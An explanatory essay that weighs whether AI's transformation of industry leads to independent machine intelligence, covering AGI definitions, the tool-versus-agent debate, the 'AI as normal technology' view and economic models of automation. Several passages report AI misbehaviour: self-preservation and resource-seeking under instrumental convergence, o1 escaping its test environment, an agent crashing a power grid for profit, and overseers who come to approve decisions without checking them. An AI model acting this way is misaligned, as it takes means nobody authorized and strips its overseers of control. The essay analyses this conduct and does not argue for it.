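# AI in industry: a path to independent machine intelligence, or narrower automation?

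## What counts as independent machine intelligence

Companies now routinely use artificial intelligence (AI) to write software, answer customers and do jobs they used to hire freelancers to do. Some of these systems work for hours before a person looks at the result. Some people expect this to lead to a machine that can do nearly everything a person can do and that acts on its own account. Others expect increasingly powerful tools that take over more of the work while people still decide what the work is for.

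The debate tends to mix up two claims. The causal claim is that transforming industry helps bring about independent machine intelligence, because sales to businesses pay for chips and research, AI companies use their own products to build the next ones, and firms that come to trust the products hand over more decisions. The evidential claim is that the transformation is a sign that a general and independent intelligence must be close, because machines can already do so much paid work.

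Either claim could be true without the other. Profits from fairly narrow tools might fund research that later produces something very different, in which case today's office software would have helped cause independent machine intelligence but been a poor sign that it was coming. Or a laboratory might build a general system before most firms had changed anything, and watching industry would have given little warning. Steam engines and spreadsheets both reorganised work, and nobody regarded either as an early form of machine intelligence.

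### From language model to agent

Most of these systems start from a large language model, a program that engineers train on enormous amounts of text until it can continue a given text plausibly. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. On its own, the model can only output text, so it can't open a file or send an email.

Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies the rest. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The model outputs a keyword that stands for a web search, followed by a query. The harness detects the keyword, runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then searches again or gives an answer. An agent is a model that runs in a loop like this, so that it can take many steps towards a task without a person prompting each one. A coding agent runs the same loop with different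 tools. It reads the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, note in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that GPT-4 could already call tools, mostly because instructions in the prompt explained how. OpenAI then trained o3, the model that prompted the essay, to use tools well. They also point out that an agent may work out how to use an unfamiliar software library, but the experience leaves the model unchanged, so the next user has to give it the same help again. A harness can partly compensate by saving notes for the model to reread. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, still counted continuous learning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI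 chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

It is hard to separate the model's contribution to an agent's ability from the harness's. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar puzzles with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing the whole system, but acknowledges that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

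The harness also determines what an agent can access. People can limit a model to a chat window or give the same model the password to a company's payment system.

### Four properties that come apart

"Independent machine intelligence" combines several properties that a system can have separately. Generality is the range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, that one system can do. Autonomy is how long and how widely a system acts on an assigned task without human approval or correction. Independence means that the system chooses goals no person assigned and secures the means to pursue them, such as money and computing power, without a human sponsor. A system whose goals, permissions and resources come from people is a bounded tool, however capable it is.

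Reliability is how consistently and safely a system succeeds when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly, and an average score can hide it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he published on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan gives the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. It might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, in which case a firm can give it only those, or it might fail unpredictably, with a 30% chance of failure on any task, which would make it nearly useless for unattended work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. Besides consistency, he counts three other things as part of reliability: robustness to small changes in the environment, calibration (whether the agent can tell afterwards if it got the task right) and operational safety, meaning that people can recover from a failure such as a deleted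 production database.

Some familiar cases show how far the properties can separate.

| | Generality | Reliability | Autonomy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Very high | Plays a whole game without help | None |
| Thermostat | One task | Very high | Runs for years, but controls one switch | None |
| Chatbot | Very wide | Uneven | One reply at a time | None |
| Human employee | Wide | Fairly high | Days or weeks between check-ins | Real, though the job draws on little of it |

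A thermostat runs unsupervised for longer than any chatbot, so duration is not strong evidence of independence by itself. A chatbot can discuss both contract law and knitting, but it does nothing until somebody types. The employee is a more interesting comparison. At work she pursues her employer's goals with her employer's money, much as an agent does. But she can resign, borrow from a bank and open a rival shop, and no machine in the table has comparable options.

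Firms pay for generality, reliability and autonomy. Customers for independence are much harder to imagine, since a company that automates its invoices has no use for software that might prefer a different task. Progress in industry therefore bears fairly directly on the first three properties but only indirectly on independence, and that connection needs a separate argument.

Independence also applies to both goals and means, and an agent could show one kind without the other. An agent that breaks into a system to finish an assigned task is using means nobody authorized to reach a goal someone else set. This is a serious reliability failure and may be dangerous, but it falls short of a machine setting its own goals.

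Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction between capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power, the ability to change the environment. Proving a theorem takes only capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also take power, which a system has only if its surroundings allow it. The two conclude that people can keep AI a tool at any level of capability. The distinction seems right to me, but the conclusion seems less secure because it also requires that companies keep wanting to limit AI's power and that those limits hold against a very capable system.

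 To put that garbled sentence properly: the distinction stands on its own, while the conclusion depends on those two further conditions.

### Definitions of AGI

Public debate mostly uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, where the definition included "autonomous self-control". Later definitions differ in how much of this autonomy they include.

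OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world, so no laboratory can test for it. A system might know more than any medical researcher and still be unable to do the job, because society won't let it run large experiments on people. Conversely, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a system can displace a worker through cost and scale without matching human cognition. Arguing from industrial change to AGI in the charter's sense also risks circularity, because the charter defines AGI partly by economic performance.

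Cognitive definitions compare a system with a person ability by ability. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted human psychological tests for ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging because a high score in one ability can hide the lack of another. With equal weights, a system that stored no long-term memories could still score 90%.

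Burnell and colleagues would keep a system's profile across ten faculties, including attention, metacognition and social cognition, rather than reduce it to one number. They would compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The profiles they show are of hypothetical systems because several faculties still lack good tests. Hassabis also uses AGI to mean the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he proposes testing for it by training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

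"Levels of AGI" (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with grades. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, gives the scale. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a highly capable system can rank low on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought the split between narrow and general too crude and proposed five degrees of generality.

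The same system can easily meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Aguilera Briones assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could succeed under definitions that require only performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed on the ability-by-ability standard, on "Levels of AGI" and on tests of learning new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour broadly. He did the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's puzzle scores have since weakened his finding on new skills. However, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind those puzzles, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

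Whether a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, counts as AGI also depends on the definition. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried it before its launch and called it "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His standard was matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. If AGI means consistently running a business independently, he wrote, "we are likely not there yet".

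None of these modern definitions requires a system to choose its own goals and find its own resources, so even a correct announcement that AGI had been achieved would not show that the system was independent.

### Automation and augmentation

Automation means a system does a task in a person's place, while augmentation means it helps a person who stays responsible for the task. The difference depends as much on how people use the system as on the system itself. For example, a coding agent augments a programmer who reviews every change, but it automates the work if the firm releases the agent's code without anyone reading it.

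Narayanan argues that unattended work needs a consistent agent, whereas a writer looking for ideas may want one that does something different each time. He thinks an agent can currently combine only two of three features: general purpose, high-stakes use and automation. He made this judgment in a July 2026 keynote, and better reliability could overturn it.

Whether a system automates work or assists people is not a direct measure of how general it is. A thermostat fully automates one task, while a chatbot that only assists people may cover hundreds of subjects. A hundred automated jobs would be weak evidence of general intelligence if a hundred purpose-built systems did them. The evidence would be much stronger if one system did them all, including some its developers had never prepared it for.

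### Positions at the end of 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said after Astra's release that AGI was here, though AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was still describing AGI by 30 November as an ambition without an agreed definition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on superintelligence without declaring AGI. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk claimed on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions. Narayanan compares today's knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while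 the machine does the heavy lifting, and he and Kapoor reject the idea that any AGI threshold would change that overnight.

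## Arguments that transforming industry leads to independent AI, and against

The argument that transforming industry leads to independent AI has four steps. Sales to businesses pay for the computing power behind larger models. Using those models at work supplies tasks and feedback for further training. Firms that let AI systems act with fewer approvals get ahead of firms that check every step. AI also speeds up AI research, which makes the other three steps happen sooner.

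Even if all four links hold, the result could be only more capable and more autonomous tools. Most of the published debate is about the links, and much less is about the further step to independence.

### Revenue and computing power

Training a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and running it for customers takes more. AI companies pay for the chips with revenue from sales and money from investors who expect sales to grow. With more chips, a company can train larger models, try more ideas and let a model work longer on each question. This is true whatever customers use the product for, so even a firm that only uses it to sort invoices helps pay for the next model.

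But customers influence what developers spend the money on. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor read the release of GPT-5 as a sign that developers were shifting their effort from models to products. For everyday users, much of the improvement came from a switch that picked the right model automatically. Hardly anyone had been using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although they had been available for nearly a year. OpenAI also sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on recommendations for pesticide use. This spending makes existing models more useful but probably does less to improve the next ones.

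Investors may also have to wait a long time. The IMF (2025) describes research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power affected the British economy later and less than historians had believed. The gains came only after 1830 because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. If AI pays off on a similar schedule, companies will have to fund several generations of models long before the sales they expect, and investors could give up while they wait.

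Revenue therefore plausibly leads to more capable models, at least while investors stay patient. But it does little to make them independent, because extra chips only help a company train whatever it has decided to train.

### Deployment as a source of training

Customers' work also gives AI developers training material. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Software suits this method because automated tests can supply the score. If thousands of firms use a coding agent, its developer can see which jobs go wrong and build similar training tasks.

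In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen makes the stronger claim that systems that act will learn better than systems that only observe. He compares this to a medical trial in which researchers check the results as they come in, which sometimes lets them stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. Similarly, a system that chooses which examples to study, or which experiment to run next, should learn more from the same effort.

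Language models fit this view poorly because they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written. In a 2023 update to his own work, Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on advanced AI for decades, concluded from them that a system can learn a great deal without acting. Developers later added reinforcement learning, and today's agents depend on it, so acting clearly helps, but it doesn't seem to be the source of most of the models' knowledge.

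A product can improve greatly through use while its developer decides what it learns and when. The standard example in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is a fleet of self-driving cars. The cars send their recordings to a central training process, and engineers use the results to improve the software for the whole fleet, so no single car has to learn from its own trips.

Feedback is also much easier to get for some kinds of work than for others. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of keynote slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan points out that AI does better where someone can check the answer. Much of what doctors and lawyers know is tacit, so it isn't written down for a model to read. He concludes that AI now has to learn by doing, so the speed of adoption limits the speed of innovation. If he is right, industry helps to produce more capable AI, but for the same reason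 AI can't get far ahead of industry.

### Tools, agents and approvals

The argument about competition over approvals has run the longest of the four. It began with Holden Karnofsky's proposal that developers could build very capable AI as a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would work out the route and then drive it. Karnofsky noted that most software calculates and acts in separate steps, so a programmer can usually leave out the action.

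Gwern thinks firms will not leave it out for long, mainly because people are slow. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. Suppose human approval takes up a share *h* of the total time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/*h*. If a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

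The incentive to remove the human reviewer also grows as the machine improves. Suppose a job requires an hour of machine work and an hour of human review. If the machine became ten times faster, the job would fall from 120 minutes to 66, and review would take up 91% of that time. Removing the reviewer would then cut the job to 6 minutes, making it eleven times faster.

Gwern's best historical example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing and people picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because a person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Gwern expects human supervisors elsewhere to lose their skills in a similar way, until they approve decisions without really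 checking them.

Amdahl's law doesn't account for errors. In the invented job, suppose one unreviewed result in fifty causes damage that takes 100 hours to repair. Skipping the review saves one hour per job but adds an average of two hours of repairs, so a sensible firm keeps the reviewer. Chess is unusual because the worst outcome of an error is a lost game. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to use them will always be there. How quickly firms adopt agents depends a lot on reliability, which Narayanan's team found had improved far more slowly than accuracy.

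Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can simply give advice, which makes it as capable as a tool, and it performs better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. More importantly, it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas a firm must choose between actual products and may reasonably pay for one that can't delete its records.

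Drexler argues that firms can buy any AI capability they want without anyone building a single, unified agent that improves itself and pursues its own plans. He calls the alternative comprehensive AI services. One service translates, another designs circuits, another runs a delivery fleet, and some develop new services on request. Each has a limited job, but together they can do everything a general intelligence could. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in his term as "general" does in AGI. Firms may still buy agents, which he described as useful products within this system rather than the centre of it.

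Drexler argues that buyers care about the scope, quality and price of a service, and that a unified agent has no obvious advantage on any of these. With separate components, engineers can also test each one alone, have two systems compete on the same problem and use a third to look for faults. Drexler discusses the example of an AI told to cure cancer, which other writers had used to show how a broad goal might lead a machine to steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Medical research consists of thousands of different tasks, from modelling cells to reviewing budgets, and the law already requires human oversight of many of them. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of that as one task for one machine.

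Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones when discussing human approval. He argues that armies will hand missile guidance to AI, and firms high-frequency trading, because speed decides who wins. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People can also decide slowly, in advance, to authorise a very fast reaction, as in American nuclear strategy, which took decades to plan but includes responses within minutes. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

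This argument seems right about what leaders will want, but less convincing about how much control they will keep. A company's strategy consists partly of thousands of small decisions about prices, suppliers and hiring. If machines make all of those, the options presented to executives may not matter much. People could gradually lose control in this way without any single system becoming independent. The options may also be presented misleadingly. Gwern repeats the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out a serious drawback or make it look attractive, and Drexler himself worries that competition will favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

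Language models have complicated both positions. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he acknowledged that this made general agents easier to build and that somebody probably would, although he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable than a collection of services. Agents have since become ordinary commercial products. AI companies are building them because users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

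Gwern was right that customers would want software that acts, and Drexler was right that they would mostly want it to act on particular jobs. A coding agent fits both descriptions because it edits the files itself and stops when the job is done. Competition to sell such software pushes firms to build systems that can work unsupervised for longer, but it doesn't require systems with projects of their own.

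The remaining link, AI research done by AI, would strengthen the other three if it held. Drexler again argues that the process doesn't have to happen within a single machine. A laboratory could automate its research with many specialised systems, each improving some part of the technology, without any of them rewriting itself.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the chain runs nearly as fast as its supporters expect. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard says their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity, and quotes its complaint that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Despite the word "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor expect profound effects on work, and they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title. Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review each other's work,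 also predicted that readers would misinterpret the label.

Their framework divides the route from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers first improve the methods and capabilities of models. Companies then turn the models into products, such as coding agents built around language models. Early adopters next find out by trial and error what the products are good for. Programmers, for example, first accepted whatever code the model produced and have since developed more careful ways of working. In the last stage, organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in programming. In his keynote for AI as Normal Technology, he speculates that firms may eventually stop buying standard software and have programs made for each team, which could leave little for software companies to do.

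His main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with shafts and belts carrying power to every machine. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine, left the rest of the building as it was and were disappointed. Electricity's main advantage was that it could power machines wherever they stood, so a factory could arrange them in the order of production. Working this out took about 40 years and changed how firms trained, hired and fired people. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* cites a similar figure from the economic historian Paul David, who found that American factories needed nearly half a century to reorganise around the dynamo.

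The electrification of factories is good evidence that better machinery doesn't reorganise a firm by itself. It is weaker evidence about how long reorganising around AI will take, because an AI system, unlike a dynamo, can help with the work by drafting new procedures, converting old files and training staff. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though everyone involved can see the harm the delay does. The obstacles there are institutional, and more capable engineers or AI systems wouldn't remove them.

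The two authors don't predict that AI progress will stall. They think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because their claim concerns what happens after AI leaves the laboratory. This protects the theory from most AI news, which is a little too convenient. But if large firms rebuilt themselves around AI in three or four years, that would be strong evidence against it.

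In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to the goals that AI companies announce. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike intelligence, superintelligence and a transformed economy as four separate dimensions, and claims that none implies any of the others. People in the field often assume instead that recursive self-improvement would quickly lead to humanlike intelligence, and then to the other two.

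He points out that self-improvement can mean anything from a modest search, in which a program tries thousands of small changes to a training recipe and keeps the ones that work, to replacing the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. Software has done the former for years. He expects early self-improvement to help most with easily measured things such as speed, and much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly. Superintelligence would also face limits outside the computer. Testing a new treatment can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes precise weather forecasts a year ahead impossible.

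He does agree with people who say AGI is already here if they mean that current models are capable enough to transform the economy eventually. Firms would still need a couple of decades to connect the models to their existing systems, make them dependable, supply missing knowledge and get regulations changed.

The logic is hard to fault, but progress on one dimension can raise the chance of progress on another without implying it, just as smoking raises the chance of lung cancer. The size of that effect matters, and a machine that replaced every AI researcher would presumably make it large. Narayanan allows for this, since he says the framework holds until some discontinuity, possibly self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones.

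### The critics

Scott Alexander and his co-authors replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They had previously written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander treats self-improvement as the central disagreement and was surprised that their essay hardly discussed it. They say they gave it little attention because better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the machine. Alexander also disputes their account of how quickly people are adopting AI.

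The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that human brains evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misunderstood what they meant by human ability. They argued that modern forecasters can predict elections because they have polls, training and computers, which people on the savanna lacked. In their view, AI is another such tool, so progress in AI will improve human forecasters too.

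The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, criticises this answer. It argues that if AI is always compared with a person who has the latest AI, every improvement in the machine also improves the person, so AI can hardly win. The essay recalls that Garry Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers after he lost to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and that the human partners eventually became useless. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because raw computing speed is decisive there. oliviahelens responds with the example of protein structure prediction, where the program AlphaFold raised accuracy from about 40% to about 90% on a problem that speed alone had not solved. The essay also cites a Forecasting Research Institute trend line that shows language models matching the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't refute the original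 prediction, but it would make it look fragile.

The critics' more fundamental objection to the electricity comparison is that earlier machines helped people act on their thoughts, while AI does some of the thinking. On this view, slow adoption is evidence about institutions and very little about the technology, and a slow change can still be unlike any before it. oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. This is a large concession about the next decade of business, but it matters much less for what AI eventually becomes.

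Another objection comes from an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. Some readers ask whether a machine that could effectively run Apple would already be close to AGI, and how anyone could call it normal. Running a large company involves lawsuits, product launches, rivals and personal feuds, often in combinations nobody has seen before. A system that handled all of this well would need something like human generality. One possible answer is that the executive might consult dozens of narrower systems instead of one. That depends on whether corporate strategy splits into separate skills, which nobody really knows.

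The objection is a good reason not to call AI "normal", but it concerns AI's generality rather than its independence. An AI adviser with no bank account and no authority could be brilliant and still be a bounded tool. That would change if the executive approved every recommendation without reading it, because human control would then be only nominal. In his keynote for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan describes a future in which AI owns and runs companies as dystopian, however well-behaved the AI might be, and calls for policy to prevent it. His case for AI remaining a tool therefore depends partly on a political programme that could fail.

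Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have argued for years that language models are the wrong route to humanlike intelligence. LeCun argues that predicting text doesn't give a machine a working model of the physical world, which it would need to foresee the results of its actions and plan. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks generalise unreliably to situations unlike their training data, and he wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. If they are right, revenue and customer feedback from industry may mostly refine a kind of machine that never becomes fully general, though the revenue could also pay for research into a better kind.

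Narayanan also suspects that current models lack a form of human creativity, the ability to reorganise concepts while working on a problem. He takes from the AI researcher François Chollet the argument that people seem to build their ideas from a small stock of simple concepts. Someone who sleeps on a problem may come back with a better way of seeing it. Narayanan presents these ideas as hypotheses that need testing. oliviahelens points to mathematics as evidence against such limits, including an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Narayanan acknowledges a few such exceptions in narrow fields, but it isn't clear how many would change his mind.

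### From longer delegation to independence

Suppose the optimists are right, and in a few years firms leave agents to work alone for months. An agent that used to fix one bug would then maintain a whole product. It would have much more autonomy, but the firm would still choose the product, pay for the computers and be able to switch the agent off. Showing that such agents would become independent requires a separate argument about goals.

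The best argument that transforming industry leads to independent AI is instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose version Drexler sets out before criticising it, observed that very different final goals require many of the same intermediate steps. For almost any long task, it helps a system to stay switched on, to keep its goal from being changed, and to gain money, computing power, better technology and greater intelligence. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the example of a machine that has to play the best possible game of chess. It could pursue that modest-looking goal by converting every available resource into more chess-playing hardware. Nobody would have to program a desire for resources, because a good enough planner would work out that they help.

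The same argument might apply to a tool that only makes plans. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking such a tool for the most efficient way to reach a goal with its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may well include giving it a larger role.

Training could add to the problem. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training a system to succeed at harder tasks also makes it more persistent. Its evidence includes OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. The system did find a means that nobody had offered it, but its goal came from the people who set the test.

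Drexler replies that the argument applies only to goals without limits in scope or time. A translation program's task is to translate a given sentence, and seizing a data centre wouldn't help with that, however intelligent the program became. He thinks practically all useful work divides into tasks like this, with a deadline and a budget. Developers can also train systems to avoid activity that doesn't serve the task, since customers won't want to pay for it. An economy full of such systems would still accumulate resources and improve its technology, as economies already do, but he sees no reason to attribute a will to it.

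The reply seems correct for invoices and translations, but less secure for the assignments that longer delegation makes possible. In one of Drexler's own examples, a system trained by reinforcement learning and connected to the internet is told to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid to make sure they do. The goal of making as much money as possible has no natural end point, and many firms would give a similar goal to an agent running a business. A firm could set a spending limit and a closing date instead, but a competitor might not.

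Even a machine that decided for itself how to make money would be only partly independent, because a person chose that goal. It would be fully independent only if its final goals also changed, either because training produced goals its developers never intended or because someone deliberately built it to choose its own. Drexler expects scientific curiosity to tempt people to build a machine that chooses its own goals, even if no customer wants one.

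## Economic models of disruption by tools

A machine can put people out of work without having goals of its own. Economists who model automation mostly leave goals out and treat AI as capital, like a loom or a lorry, which a firm buys when the machine does a task more cheaply than a worker.

### Tasks, prices and jobs

Many of these models build on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who divide production into tasks rather than jobs. A firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. A law firm might have software sort documents while a lawyer still argues the case.

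When a machine takes over a task from workers, it lowers the demand for labour. Economists call this the displacement effect. The product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere. Both create work in the tasks that people still do, which is called the productivity effect. Over time, firms also come up with new tasks in which people have the advantage, as they did with computer repair. Of these effects, Acemoglu most doubts the new-task effect in the case of AI. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says that nobody yet knows where the new tasks for people will come from.

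Whether jobs disappear also depends on the customers. Suppose AI removes 40% of the labour hours in a product, labour is the only cost, and the price falls in step. Both the hours per unit and the price are then 0.6 times what they were. The price elasticity of demand, *ε*, measures how strongly sales respond to the price, and if it stays constant, sales become 0.6^(−*ε*) times their old level. Employment is hours per unit multiplied by units sold:

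0.6 × 0.6^(−*ε*) = 0.6^(1 − *ε*)

The same technology reduces 100 workers to about 77 if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, leaves the number at 100 if it is 1, and raises it to about 129 if it is 1.5. People who need one tax return a year won't buy more because the price has fallen, but a company that can now afford custom software might order a lot of it.

The example leaves out the cost of AI, the possibility that firms keep the savings as profit, and costs such as materials and rent, which don't fall just because labour gets cheaper. If labour is only half the cost, the price falls by 20% rather than 40%, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the 100 workers become about 84. Keeping all 100 would require an elasticity of about 2.3. The formula also leaves out who gets the jobs, what they pay, new tasks, and changes in other industries. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence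 and the Labor Market*, found both forces in real firms: AI reduced demand for the most exposed occupations, but the firms that adopted it needed more labour overall, so the net effect on employment was modest.

### The gain for a whole economy

To add up savings like these across an economy, economists use a version of a result known as Hulten's theorem. As long as AI works by making tasks cheaper, the gain is roughly

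productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

where each task counts in proportion to its cost. If AI affects 5% of tasks and makes them 14% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.7%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.07% a year, which hardly anyone would notice.

Those inputs are invented, but the answer is close to a well-known forecast. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) applied the rule to existing estimates of how many tasks AI could affect and how much it helped with them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the 2024 working paper version, puts his result at about 0.06% a year. According to MIT, he estimated that AI would increase US GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over a decade, compared with GDP growth of about 3% a year since 1947.

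Two years later, national statistics can't show whether he was right, because ordinary fluctuations would hide such a small effect. The inputs to his calculation are easier to check. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracked thousands of companies' spending on online freelancers and AI providers from 2021 to 2025. The most exposed firms replaced each dollar of freelance work with about three cents of AI. Using a 97% saving in the example above raises the gain from 0.7% to nearly 5%. That would be far too generous an estimate for the economy as a whole, because firms replace the easiest work first, and payments to AI providers don't include the time employees spend writing prompts and checking the results.

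Other evidence suggests that not every task a machine could do is worth automating. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examined computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that partial automation often pays better than full automation. Such software could help zoologists with two tasks that took up 13% of their time, but model development and human oversight would have made fully automating either one too expensive. The cost barrier is probably lower for language models, since one developer can spread the cost of a model over millions of customers.

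The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned Acemoglu's empirical choices in 2024 and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. Another problem with Acemoglu's estimate is that savings may keep growing after a firm automates a task. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have occurred.

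These historical figures are unreliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the minimum gap between machines and workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. But the mechanism is plausible, and it gives good reason to think Acemoglu's forecast was too low, since he based a ten-year forecast on measurements of early AI products that would keep improving over the decade.

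### Bottlenecks

Tasks also hold each other up. If coding takes up a third of the work of making software, a project that used to take 90 days still takes 60 when coding is free. The whole process becomes at most

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

times as fast. This is the same arithmetic that Gwern applied to human approvals, with design, testing and meetings now causing the delay. It assumes that each product needs as much of this other work as before. A team could beat the limit if free code let it skip some design work, perhaps by building five versions and keeping the one that customers liked.

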